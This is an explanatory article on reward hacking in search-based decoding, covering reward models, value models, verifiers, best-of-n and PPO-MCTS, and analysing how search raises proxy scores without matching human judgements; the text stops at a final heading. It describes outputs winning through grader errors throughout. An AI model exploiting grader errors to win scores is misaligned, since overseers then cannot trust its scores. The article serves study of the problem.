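# Reward hacking in search-based decoding and the validity of learned graders

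## What does search-based decoding search for, and what scores it?

Search-based decoding is a way to get better text from a language model without further training. The language model generates many candidate texts, or many candidate continuations of one text. A second model, the grader, scores each candidate, and the search keeps whatever scores highest. The score is a proxy for something nobody can compute directly, such as whether an answer is correct or whether people would prefer it. More search produces better text as long as high scores correspond to good text. Reward hacking occurs when a candidate wins because of an error in the grader.

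### Text as a series of choices

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it, and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time; sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

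$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response that comes before token $t$.

The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a function that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the usual translation to language models: the state is the prompt plus the partial response, the action is the next token, and one response is one episode. The fit is close, because the next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, and adding a token determines the next state exactly. This determinism also makes search practical. Unlike a robot, which often cannot undo a physical action, a decoder can return to any earlier point in the text and try a different token with some extra computation.

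*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that many implementations treat the entire response as a single action with a single reward, rather than treating each token as an action. The whole-response view requires a grader only for finished texts, while the token-level view requires one that can score a partial response.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

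Several of the graders that people use in search are by-products of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgements of their output. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a complete response. The standard assumption linking the numbers to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

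$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The chosen response, as Lambert notes, is often only better than the alternative rather than correct in any absolute sense, and a reward model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

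The last stage trains the policy against the reward model, classically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the policy's weights so that tokens which led to a better score than expected become more probable. It also clips the updates, to keep the policy from changing too much at once. To have an expectation to compare with, PPO trains a value model alongside the policy. The goal is to maximise

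$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when $\pi$ favours text that was improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this movement.

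OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early instruction-following model that established the recipe, already used this penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes applying it at every token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Lambert, in a September 2026 edition, reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer instead of a reward model.

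### Kinds of grader

For the prompt "Pens cost $2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?", a partial reply might be "Twelve pens make four packs of three." The complete reply adds "Four packs at $2 each cost $6." The first sentence is correct, but the second is wrong because the answer is $8. Each kind of grader performs a different task on these two texts.

| Grader | What it predicts | On the partial reply | On the complete reply |
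|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Which of two complete responses people prefer | No dependable score, since its training data held finished responses | One number, meaningful only next to the number for another reply |
| Value model | The reward to expect if a particular policy finishes the text | A forecast averaged over the ways that policy might go on | A forecast of the reward model's score, with nothing left to write |
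| Outcome verifier | Whether the final answer is correct | Probability that the solution ends in the right answer | A low probability, if the verifier is accurate |
| Process reward model | Whether each step is correct | A high score for the one step | High for the first step, low for the second |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its written instructions ask for | A comment or rating, if the instructions ask for one | A verdict in words, often a choice between two replies |

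Because the reward model was trained on preferences, it may well rank this tidy, wrong reply above a garbled one that gets $8. That depends on what the people who compared replies for the training data noticed and cared about.

Suppose the policy, continuing from the first sentence, would reach $8 four times in five, and the reward model gives those replies 2.0 and the others 0.5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the value model should score the partial reply at 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. The same sentence would have a lower value under a policy that was worse at multiplication, so a value model is specific to one policy and may mislead when paired with another. It also reproduces the reward model's mistakes, since it predicts the reward model's score. It can even start as a copy of the reward model, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports doing, following InstructGPT.

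Value models are not always available. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Don't throw away your value model!* that developers usually deployed only the policy and neither saved nor released the value model. Some newer training algorithms never create one. Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced and used for its R1 reasoning model, compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a value model.

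Verifiers score correctness rather than preference. For an outcome verifier, developers label whole solutions by their final answer and train the model to predict that label, commonly at every token. Lambert points out that this is close to a value model. However, the verifier's targets are fixed labels collected beforehand, while the value model's come from fresh attempts by the current policy. An outcome verifier's labels contain no information about the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. A process reward model needs a label for each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. These labels record whether a step is true, not whether it helps, so "Twelve is an even number" would pass even if it didn't help find the price of the pens.

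A language-model judge is a general language model prompted with instructions for evaluating replies, though developers can also train a model specially for the job. One widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, has the judge give a short explanation and then choose A, B or tie. It also includes instructions to ignore the replies' length and order, because both can sway the verdict. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

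### Three ways of using a score

Best-of-n is the simplest search. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it in three lines: draw $n$ complete responses from the policy, score each one, return the one with the highest score. The $n$ responses are independent, so a computer can generate them in parallel, and the grader only ever has to deal with finished text. How far the procedure moves the output from the original policy has a simple formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to compare it with training:

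$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. It is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 samples, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples.

Step-level beam search applies the grader to unfinished text. The decoder might hold four partial solutions. The policy proposes several next steps for each, say, four, and the grader scores the sixteen longer texts. The decoder keeps the four highest-scoring texts for the next round. A process reward model suits this task, and Lambert lists pruning low-scoring branches among its uses. The search does not return to pruned branches, so if the grader scores a good opening too low, that opening is never completed.

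Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) waits longer before committing to a continuation. It builds a tree in which each node is a partial text and each branch a possible continuation. In each round, called a simulation, it follows branches that have scored well or that it has seldom visited, adds a new node, scores it, and updates the average scores of all the nodes above it. After a set number of simulations, it commits to one continuation, usually the most visited branch, and starts again from there. Liu and colleagues run this procedure token by token, using PPO's policy to propose tokens and PPO's value model to score nodes.

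Each method has settings that control how strongly the search favours high scores: $n$ for best-of-n, the number of texts kept and steps proposed for beam search, and the number of simulations for MCTS. This strength is generally called optimisation pressure.

### Proxy score and intended property

The search maximises a proxy score rather than the property its users want, such as correctness. Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law to describe the problem this can cause: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

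To observe that in an experiment, researchers need a second measurement, the gold score, that the search does not optimise. Human judgements are expensive and a study of this kind needs a great many, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10% for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They could then compute both scores for any text the policy produced. They acknowledge that the gold model's labels can differ from what people intend, and that the experiment cannot detect that part of the error. In mathematics and programming, the gold score can be more direct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

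*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by comparing the proxy score with the true reward. It considers any selection method with a setting that, when raised, increases both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence from the original policy. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the expected true reward is lower than it was at the threshold, even though the proxy score and the divergence keep rising. The literature also calls this range of settings overoptimisation. In everyday use, reward hacking also includes single responses that win through the grader's errors while the average true reward is still improving. An experimenter who looks only at averages will miss these responses.

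### Hacking without training

Most discussion of reward hacking concerns training, where the policy's weights change until it readily produces the exploiting text. Search leaves the weights unchanged and affects only which outputs are kept. Gui and colleagues describe the resulting loss of quality as arising "with not a single weight updated", purely from the number of candidates, $n$. In principle, reducing $n$ or switching off the search therefore restores the policy's ordinary behaviour. A policy that has learned to exploit its reward model in training continues to do so in every later response, whether or not a grader is present.

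Best-of-n also limits how much more likely any response can become. It can return a response only if that response is among the $n$ samples, and the chance of this is at most $n$ times the response's original probability. With $n = 100$, a text that the policy would write once in a million attempts can be returned at most once in ten thousand. Unpenalised training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that both the gains and the later losses took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it is useful within either one.

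The two kinds of pressure can also combine. RLHF moves a policy towards text that its reward model scores highly. Searching that policy's output with the same reward model, or with the value model trained to predict its scores, optimises against the same errors a second time.

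## How does a value model from RLHF steer decoding?

Liu and colleagues' PPO-MCTS is a tree search that uses the value model left over from PPO training as its grader. In one example, the policy was trained to continue negative openings in a positive tone. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy's most probable next token is "bad", and the sentence stays negative. With the search, "person" ranks first and the sentence turns positive. The ranking changes because the search uses the value model's forecasts for texts a few tokens further on.

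### What the value model does in training

When a 200-token response gets a high score from the reward model, PPO still has to estimate how much each token contributed to that score. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes the value model as PPO's way of doing this.

In PPO each token has its own reward. For most tokens this is only the KL penalty, and the last token also gets the reward model's score:

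$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

Here the state $s_t$ is the prompt and the response before token $t$. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.7 and the reference policy gives it 0.35. With $\beta = 0.15$, which Liu and colleagues used in two of their experiments, the penalty is 0.15 × log 2, or about 0.10. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference policy gets a small bonus, although some implementations set this bonus to zero.

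The return $G_t$ adds up the rewards from token $t$ to the end. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The value model $V$ learns to predict the return, and the difference between the two is the advantage, which tells PPO whether to make a token more or less probable:

$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}, \qquad \text{loss} = \big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

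The prediction that minimises squared error is the average return over the policy's possible continuations. Comparing unfinished texts during a search requires this same average.

The search needs the value model, but developers had little reason to keep it after training because sampling from the finished policy doesn't use it. Users need saved copies of both models to run the code on the page *ppo mcts* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), so in practice only people who trained the policy themselves or whose supplier released both can use the method. *TPPO* (2026), a method for reasoning models, still trains a value model.

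### One simulation, step by step

For each token it chooses, PPO-MCTS runs $S$ simulations on a tree whose root is the text so far. Each node $s$ has a visit count $N(s)$ and a mean value $\bar{V}(s)$. Each branch has a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from adding token $a$.

A simulation begins by selecting a path. Starting at the root, it takes the branch with the highest total in

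$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\, \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')} \right]$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The Q-value favours tokens that have done well so far. The rest of the formula favours tokens that are probable under the policy and that the search has seldom tried. Selection repeats at each node down the tree until it arrives at one that no earlier simulation has explored.

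Next, in the expansion step, the policy computes probabilities for the token after the new node, and the $k$ most probable tokens become branches. The search can't choose a token outside this list, even if the value model would have scored it highly.

The value model then evaluates the new node. At this point, some versions of MCTS continue the text to its end and score the result, but Liu and colleagues skip this to save time. If the text is already complete, the algorithm is meant to use the reward model's score. In three of their four tasks, they used the value model's forecast even for complete texts, so it was the only grader in the search. They did this partly because they didn't want to assume access to the reward they were trying to improve. They acknowledge that PPO does not train the value model to match the reward on complete texts.

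Finally, the search backs the result up from the new node to the root, updating everything on the path:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \bar{V}(s'), \qquad \bar{V}(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}, \qquad N(s) \leftarrow N(s) + 1$$

The term $r(s,a)$ is the step reward from training, which includes the KL penalty, so the penalty also applies during the search. Computing it requires the reference policy and the right value of $\beta$. Without them, one can use $\bar{V}(s')$ in place of $Q(s,a)$, but this drops the penalty, and Liu and colleagues warn that it increases the risk of reward hacking. They had to make this substitution in their chatbot experiment, where PPO had rescaled the rewards and adjusted $\beta$ during training.

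After the last simulation, the decoder picks a token according to the visit counts at the root:

$$p(a \mid s) \propto N(s')^{1/\tau}$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the most visited token is always chosen. Higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be chosen. Using visit counts has an advantage over taking the highest value, because a token with one very high score becomes the most visited only if later simulations keep returning to it.

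### A worked example

Suppose the root has a value of 0 and only two tokens can follow it. The policy gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, while the value model scores the text ending in A at −1 and the text ending in B at +1. This example uses $c = 1$ and omits discounting and the KL penalty. The search evaluates the root before the first simulation, so the root's visit count starts at 1. Both Q-values start at the root's value, 0.

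| Simulation | Total for A | Total for B | Branch taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | A, whose Q-value becomes −1 |
| 2 | −1 + 0.49 = −0.51 | 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 | B, whose Q-value becomes +1 |
| 3 | −1 + 0.61 = −0.39 | 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 | B again, and on to a token after it |

B now has two visits and A has one, so at low temperature the decoder returns B, although the policy alone would pick A more than twice as often as B.

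More simulations make the result more lopsided. If every continuation of A also scores −1 and every continuation of B scores +1, simulations 2 to 34 all go to B. The 35th goes back to A because A's exploration term has been growing slowly. After 50 simulations, B has received 48 and A has received 2.

### What happens if the +1 is wrong

Even if the value model's +1 were an error and readers preferred the text with A, the totals in the table would be the same and the search would still select B. Running 50 simulations instead of three makes the choice look more decisive, but it adds no information about what readers prefer.

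Look-ahead corrects some errors. In the third simulation, the search passes through B to a longer text, and the backup rule replaces B's rating with the average of the ratings below it. If the value model rates that longer text −1, B's Q-value immediately drops from +1 to −1, and the fourth simulation returns to A. If A's continuations are also rated −1, the search then depends on the policy's preference, and A leads by three visits to two after the fifth simulation.

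A rating error does little harm if it disappears after another token or two, but much more if it persists as the text continues. Suppose the reward model overrates a cheerful word wherever it appears, the value model has learned to predict those scores, and node B contains the word. Every continuation of B also contains it, so every node below B is overrated in the same way, and searching further ahead doesn't correct the error.

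The policy's probabilities give some protection against errors in the value model's ratings, but less when the value model gives the policy's most probable token a low rating. Suppose instead that B has a probability of only 0.01 and A, with 0.99, still has a rating of 0, the same as the root. The search then won't try B until the 100th simulation, so with a budget of 50 an error in B's rating has no effect. But if A's rating is −1, the search tries B in the second simulation, even at a probability of 0.01.

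### Why the starting values matter

PPO-MCTS gives untried branches their parent's value instead of the zero used in standard MCTS, a change Liu and colleagues call critical. In the example, both rules give the same value because the root's value happened to be 0. But Q-values from PPO can be in the tens, which they attribute to implementation details such as rescaling the rewards in every training batch.

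If we add 10 to each value in the example, the root is worth 10, A 9 and B 11. With Q-values starting at zero, the first simulation picks A as before. A's Q-value becomes 9 while B's is still 0, so in the second comparison A scores 9.49 and B scores 0.42. B's exploration term grows only with the square root of the number of simulations, and B's score doesn't catch up with A's until around the 900th. A search with 50 simulations therefore stays on A and never evaluates B, which the value model scores higher. The search behaves like greedy decoding but uses much more compute.

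If both branches start at 10, the comparisons are the same as in the table with 10 added to each side, so the search tries B second. Another option is to raise $c$, which gives exploration more weight. Liu and colleagues found that this restored variety in the output but eventually lowered the success rate. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) instead rescales Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values seen in the tree so far.

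### What the search costs

Ordinary sampling runs the policy once per token. PPO-MCTS runs both the policy and the value model in every simulation, so with $S$ simulations per token and models of the same size, it is about $2S$ times slower by the paper's naive estimate. The sentiment experiments used $S = 50$, which means roughly 2,000 model runs for a 20-token continuation instead of 20. Caching earlier computations speeds up both methods by the same factor.

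The decoder can save some computation by keeping the tree below the token it chose and starting the next search from it. If $S$ simulations go to $k$ branches, the most visited branch must hold at least $S/k$ of the nodes, rounded up. With $S$ and $k$ both at 50, this guarantees only one node, but the usual saving is much larger. In the worked example, 48 of the 50 new nodes lie at or below B. Leblond and colleagues also halved the computation by building one network that outputs both the policy's probabilities and the value.

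### Why not score partial text with the reward model?

The value model learns to predict the reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for not using the reward model directly to steer decoding: it has usually been trained only on complete responses, and it isn't tailored to the policy generating the text, because it dates from before PPO or comes from somewhere else entirely. When they replaced the value model with the reward model on the sentiment task, both the success rate and the fluency fell.

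Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may assign any score to an incomplete one, because incomplete texts never enter the loss. In their extreme case, the reward model gives 0 to every partial text and the correct score to the finished one. It fits the preference data perfectly but gives a decoder no guidance before the last token.

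The theorem describes what the training permits. Real reward models are neural networks that use the same weights for texts of every length, so their scores for partial text will probably be somewhat related to their scores for complete text. But this isn't guaranteed, and it is hard to tell from the training loss whether it holds.

Rashid and colleagues propose also training the reward model on the beginnings of responses. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length and keep the original label. With enough data, the resulting scores reflect the chance that a response with one beginning will beat a response with another. This adds the missing training on partial text, but the scores predict how responses would turn out if they were completed by whatever wrote the preference data, which may not resemble the policy now in use.

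A later proposal, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), scores a partial text by its best possible completion instead of the average one. If one completion in a thousand earns a reward of 2.0 and the rest earn 0.5, the best-completion score is 2.0, while the value model should predict about 0.50. The average is the right score if the policy will finish the text without search, and the maximum is right if the search is strong enough to find the rare good completion. PPO-MCTS falls between these cases because it keeps searching at every later token. Its value model predicts the reward the policy would earn without search, so even a perfect one would not quite predict the reward of the text that the search produces.

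When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value models on mathematical reasoning, with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, the value models barely beat random choice at ranking alternative next steps. This is a more serious problem for search than for training, so a value model can be good enough for PPO and still be a poor grader. PPO subtracts the forecast $V(s_t)$ from the return, and that forecast is the same whichever token comes next. As long as PPO uses the full return, an error in the forecast makes training noisier but doesn't favour a wrong token. A search compares the forecasts for candidate continuations, so an error in any of them can change which one it picks.

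It is unclear how far this result extends beyond mathematics. Most reasoning steps in those experiments hardly changed the chance of solving the problem, which makes ranking them hard, and the reward was correctness rather than a learned preference score. Sentiment may well be easier to forecast from a few words. But one can check a value model's accuracy by sampling several continuations of a partial text from the policy, averaging their rewards, and comparing the average with the model's forecast. Kazemnejad and colleagues use such averages in place of the value model during training, and *TPPO* compares its value model's forecasts with them.

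### Earlier searches with a value model

The idea came from board games, where AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy, a value network and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in 2016. In *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, He, Lu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the quality score a partial translation would get once the translation model completed it. Their decoder combined this prediction with each word's probability during beam search.

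Other researchers used a classifier in place of the value network. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) ran MCTS with a classifier trained to tell human text from machine text. Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022), in *PPL-MCTS*, used classifiers for sentiment and emotion, and noted that such a classifier may be reliable only when a text is nearly finished. One remedy is a roll-out, in which the language model continues the text and the classifier scores the longer version. Full roll-outs took too much computation for long reviews, but a roll-out of only 10 tokens raised accuracy from 89% to 95% on French product reviews. *Enabling arbitrary translation objectives with Adaptive Tree Search* (2022) used no trained value network and instead completed each partial text once, greedily. PPO's value model makes a single prediction from the partial text, so it doesn't need a continuation.

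The earlier method closest to PPO-MCTS came from Leblond and colleagues. They trained a translation policy, used it to translate the training sentences, and scored the results. They then trained a value network to predict those scores from every point in each translation. PPO instead trains the value model alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues believe they were the first to use such a jointly trained policy and value model for MCTS.

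The translation work also examined why values can be hard to learn. One of the quality scores was BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation that the decoder never sees. From the source sentence and a partial translation, the value network predicted this score with an average error of 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the finished translation, the error was still 0.111. Replacing the source with the human reference cut the error to 0.065 for partial translations and 0.002 for finished ones. The hard part was judging the translation; predicting how it would end added almost no difficulty. With value networks this weak, running more simulations soon stopped improving the translations' scores and then lowered them.

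Leblond and colleagues also tried a score that needs no reference because it compares the translation directly with the source sentence. Values for this score were easier to learn, and more search kept improving it. But ordinary machine translations scored higher than the human ones, and the score seemed to be higher for word-for-word renderings. Translating a little more literally helped at first by keeping the translation close to the source, but with enough search the translations became less natural while their scores kept rising.

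## Does value-guided search give better text or only higher scores?

PPO-MCTS, a tree search that uses PPO's value model as its grader, improved both the text and its scores. When people compared its output with ordinary samples from the same policy, they more often chose the PPO-MCTS output as having the desired sentiment. But the gain was smaller than expected from the automatic scores, and when the target was negative sentiment, the output was less relevant to the prompt.

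### Four tests of PPO-MCTS

Liu and colleagues ran the sentiment test on GPT-2 large, which was already old in 2023. The policy had to continue a prompt from the web in the opposite tone for up to 20 tokens. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier had supplied the reward during PPO training. For the automatic score, they generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted those with the desired sentiment. For the human comparison, they drew 100 prompts for each target sentiment and two continuations per prompt from each method, which gives 200 pairs. Three crowdworkers judged each pair on sentiment, fluency and topicality (whether the continuation seemed natural and relevant, and followed from the prompt).

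The toxicity test had the same design and used Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, as the reward. The automatic score was the highest toxicity among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. In the question-answering test, the policy wrote a sentence of background knowledge to help a second model answer a commonsense question. The chatbot test used LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations.

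| Test | Automatic score: sampling → search | Raters chose: sampling vs search |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 52.4% → 86.7% positive | More positive 27% vs 49%; more fluent 37% vs 50%; more topical 44% vs 37% |
| Negative sentiment | 65.3% → 91.1% negative | More negative 29% vs 47%; more fluent 44% vs 34%; more topical 50% vs 30% |
| Toxicity | 0.188 → 0.124 | Less toxic 19% vs 27%; more fluent 43% vs 43%; more topical 37% vs 45% |
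| Question answering | 58.7% → 59.1% correct | No raters |
| Chatbot | Reward 1.72 → 1.75 | Win rate 5 points higher with search |

If we treat the 200 pairs as independent, chance could easily produce a gap of about 10 points on the sentiment questions. The sentiment gains of 22 and 18 points are well beyond that, and so is the 20-point loss of topicality for negative sentiment. That loss is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' summary that the search maintained fluency, diversity and topicality. The 7-point loss of topicality for positive sentiment and the 10-point loss of fluency for negative sentiment could be noise. So could the 8-point gain on toxicity, which the paper describes as a 30% relative margin.

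The possible loss did not show up in the automatic measure of fluency, which was perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable to that model, so a repetitive continuation can score very well without being good. Perplexity improved slightly for both sentiments, from 3.57 to 3.42 and 3.44, while raters of the negative continuations leaned towards the ordinary samples.

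The paper describes the searched knowledge as 12% more useful for question answering. Knowledge from ordinary sampling raised accuracy by 3.62 points over no knowledge, and knowledge from the search raised it by 4.04, a difference of 0.42 points. This difference is small but consistent, with all five benchmarks improving by between 0.25 and 0.65 points.

The chatbot's gain was also small. If its rewards are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.036 corresponds to a 50.9% chance of winning a comparison. The result from human raters was somewhat better, but the appendix describes the rating procedure only for sentiment and toxicity, so it is hard to know how reliable the 5-point gain is.

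### The classifier behind the success rate

The sentiment experiment follows *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a method for training a language model away from unwanted behaviour. Lu and colleagues used one sentiment classifier both as the training reward and to count successes at the end, and they used the Perspective API for both purposes in their toxicity experiment. Liu and colleagues link to the same sentiment classifier as their reward. They never name the classifier they used to count successes, but they say they follow the earlier evaluation, and they call the reward "the final objective" when explaining why the search had no access to it. They very likely used the same classifier as both the training reward and the success measure.

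In that case, the rise from 52.4% to 86.7% is a rise in the proxy score. If the classifier wrongly labels some kind of sentence as cheerful, PPO and the search will both favour such sentences, the final count will include them as successes, and only the human comparison could reveal the mistake.

We can roughly compare the two measurements. If people agreed with every classifier label and had no overall preference between texts with the same label, the searched text's lead in the human comparison would equal its lead in success rate, which was 34 points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative. The actual leads in the human comparison were 22 and 18 points, more than half as large in both cases. Some of the shortfall may come from classifier errors, and some may come from careless or inconsistent rating, which also shrinks a lead.

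The success rate is still informative about the value model. The search relied on the value model even for finished texts, so counting successes with the classifier tests whether the value model's forecasts led to text that the reward model scored highly, and they usually did.

### Taking the method apart

Liu and colleagues tried many variations on the positive-sentiment test. The first rows below change or replace the search, and the last two change how long PPO ran.

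| Variation | Positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy, ordinary sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO-MCTS with the reward model as grader | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Value model without a tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Ordinary sampling after 5 times as much PPO | 75.5% | 3.87 |
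| Ordinary sampling after 10 times as much PPO | 86.3% | 4.12 |

The version without a tree took the policy's 10 most probable tokens, scored the text ending in each, and sampled a token according to those scores. It did badly, cutting the average reward on the chatbot task from 1.72 to 0.89. But this version uses the policy's probabilities only to select the 10 candidates, whereas in PPO-MCTS they also influence the choice among candidates. The poor result may come from losing that influence as much as from losing the tree.

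With ten times the original PPO training, ordinary sampling caught up with the search, producing 86.3% positive text, though with higher perplexity. Liu and colleagues conclude that search is the better-controlled way to raise the reward, but the evidence for this is mixed. For negative sentiment, five times the training gave lower perplexity than the search, 3.37 against 3.44, but a lower success rate of 83.6%. Extra training also adds no computation at decoding time, while the search multiplies the computation per token by roughly a hundred. Combining longer training with search gave the highest success rate, 96.2%. No raters looked at that text, though their judgments would have been useful because it had been optimized more heavily against the same classifier than any other output in the study.

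More simulations also kept raising the success rate:

| Simulations per token | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64.1% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Perplexity | 2.22 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.42 |

The number of tokens the search could consider at each node rose along with the number of simulations, so these figures don't separate their effects. With one simulation and one permitted token, the search returns the policy's most probable token, which is greedy decoding. The value model has no influence in that setting, yet the success rate is already 64.1%, about 12 points above ordinary sampling. Some of the headline gain therefore probably comes from avoiding improbable tokens rather than from the value model's predictions. Greedy decoding isn't a usable substitute here, because it writes the same continuation all 25 times, while the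 full search keeps nearly as much variety as sampling.

Flattening the policy's probabilities, so that the search tries unlikely tokens sooner, had a similar effect to adding simulations. With 10 simulations per token, it raised the success rate from 67.3% to 84.2% but worsened perplexity. The classifier's score never fell as simulations or flattening increased. But raters saw only one search setting for each task, so nobody knows whether people would have preferred text from a search with fewer simulations or less flattening.

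### Why did best-of-50 gain nothing?

When the value model chose among 50 finished continuations, its choice was positive 51.5% of the time, slightly less often than a continuation picked at random. This is odd, given how well the same model guided the tree search. It also makes the best-of-n baseline in the paper's main results weak. A fairer baseline uses the reward model to choose, which gives positive text 72.2% of the time, and the tree search beats that too.

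One explanation is that PPO doesn't train the value model to score finished texts, but best-of-50 uses it only to compare those. The tree search mostly uses it to score unfinished texts, and averages many forecasts before choosing a token. This may not be the whole explanation, since the value model's forecast just before the last token should already contain most of the information about a 20-token text.

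If the reward classifier was also used to count successes, then choosing with it succeeds whenever at least one of the 50 samples is positive. A 72.2% success rate would then mean that all 50 of the policy's samples failed in the other 28% of cases. PPO-MCTS failed in only 13%, so it must have found many positive continuations that 50 ordinary samples would not have contained, as a search should. The value model was therefore scoring texts unlike most of those it was trained on.

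### Two errors a search can exploit

A text can win a value-guided search without being good in two ways. The reward model may be wrong about what people want, or the value model may be wrong about what the reward model will say. Let $u(x,y)$ be the intended property, measured on the same scale as the reward $r(x,y)$. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the value model's total error on a partial text $s$ splits into two parts:

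$$V(s) - \mathbb{E}[u(x,y) \mid s] = \underbrace{V(s) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid s]}_{\text{value-model error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - u(x,y) \mid s]}_{\text{reward-model error}}$$

The averages are over the policy's possible completions of $s$. Suppose the value model predicts a score of 1.7 for an opening, the reward model scores the opening's completions 0.9 on average, and people would score them 0.5 on average. Then the value-model error is 0.8 and the reward-model error is 0.4.

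A developer can measure the value model's error with only sampled continuations and the reward model. Best-of-50 exposed this kind of error, since the texts the value model rated highest scored no better than average on the classifier. Such a test can't detect the reward model's error. If a searched text has a high predicted reward and then earns a high reward, only people, or some other measure of the intended property, can reveal that it isn't what anyone wanted.

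The two errors also have different remedies. More samples from the policy, scored by the reward model, can correct the value model but not the reward model, because the scores contain the reward model's mistakes. A more accurate value model lets the search find high-reward text more reliably, including text that the reward model scores too highly.

### Texts the policy rarely wrote

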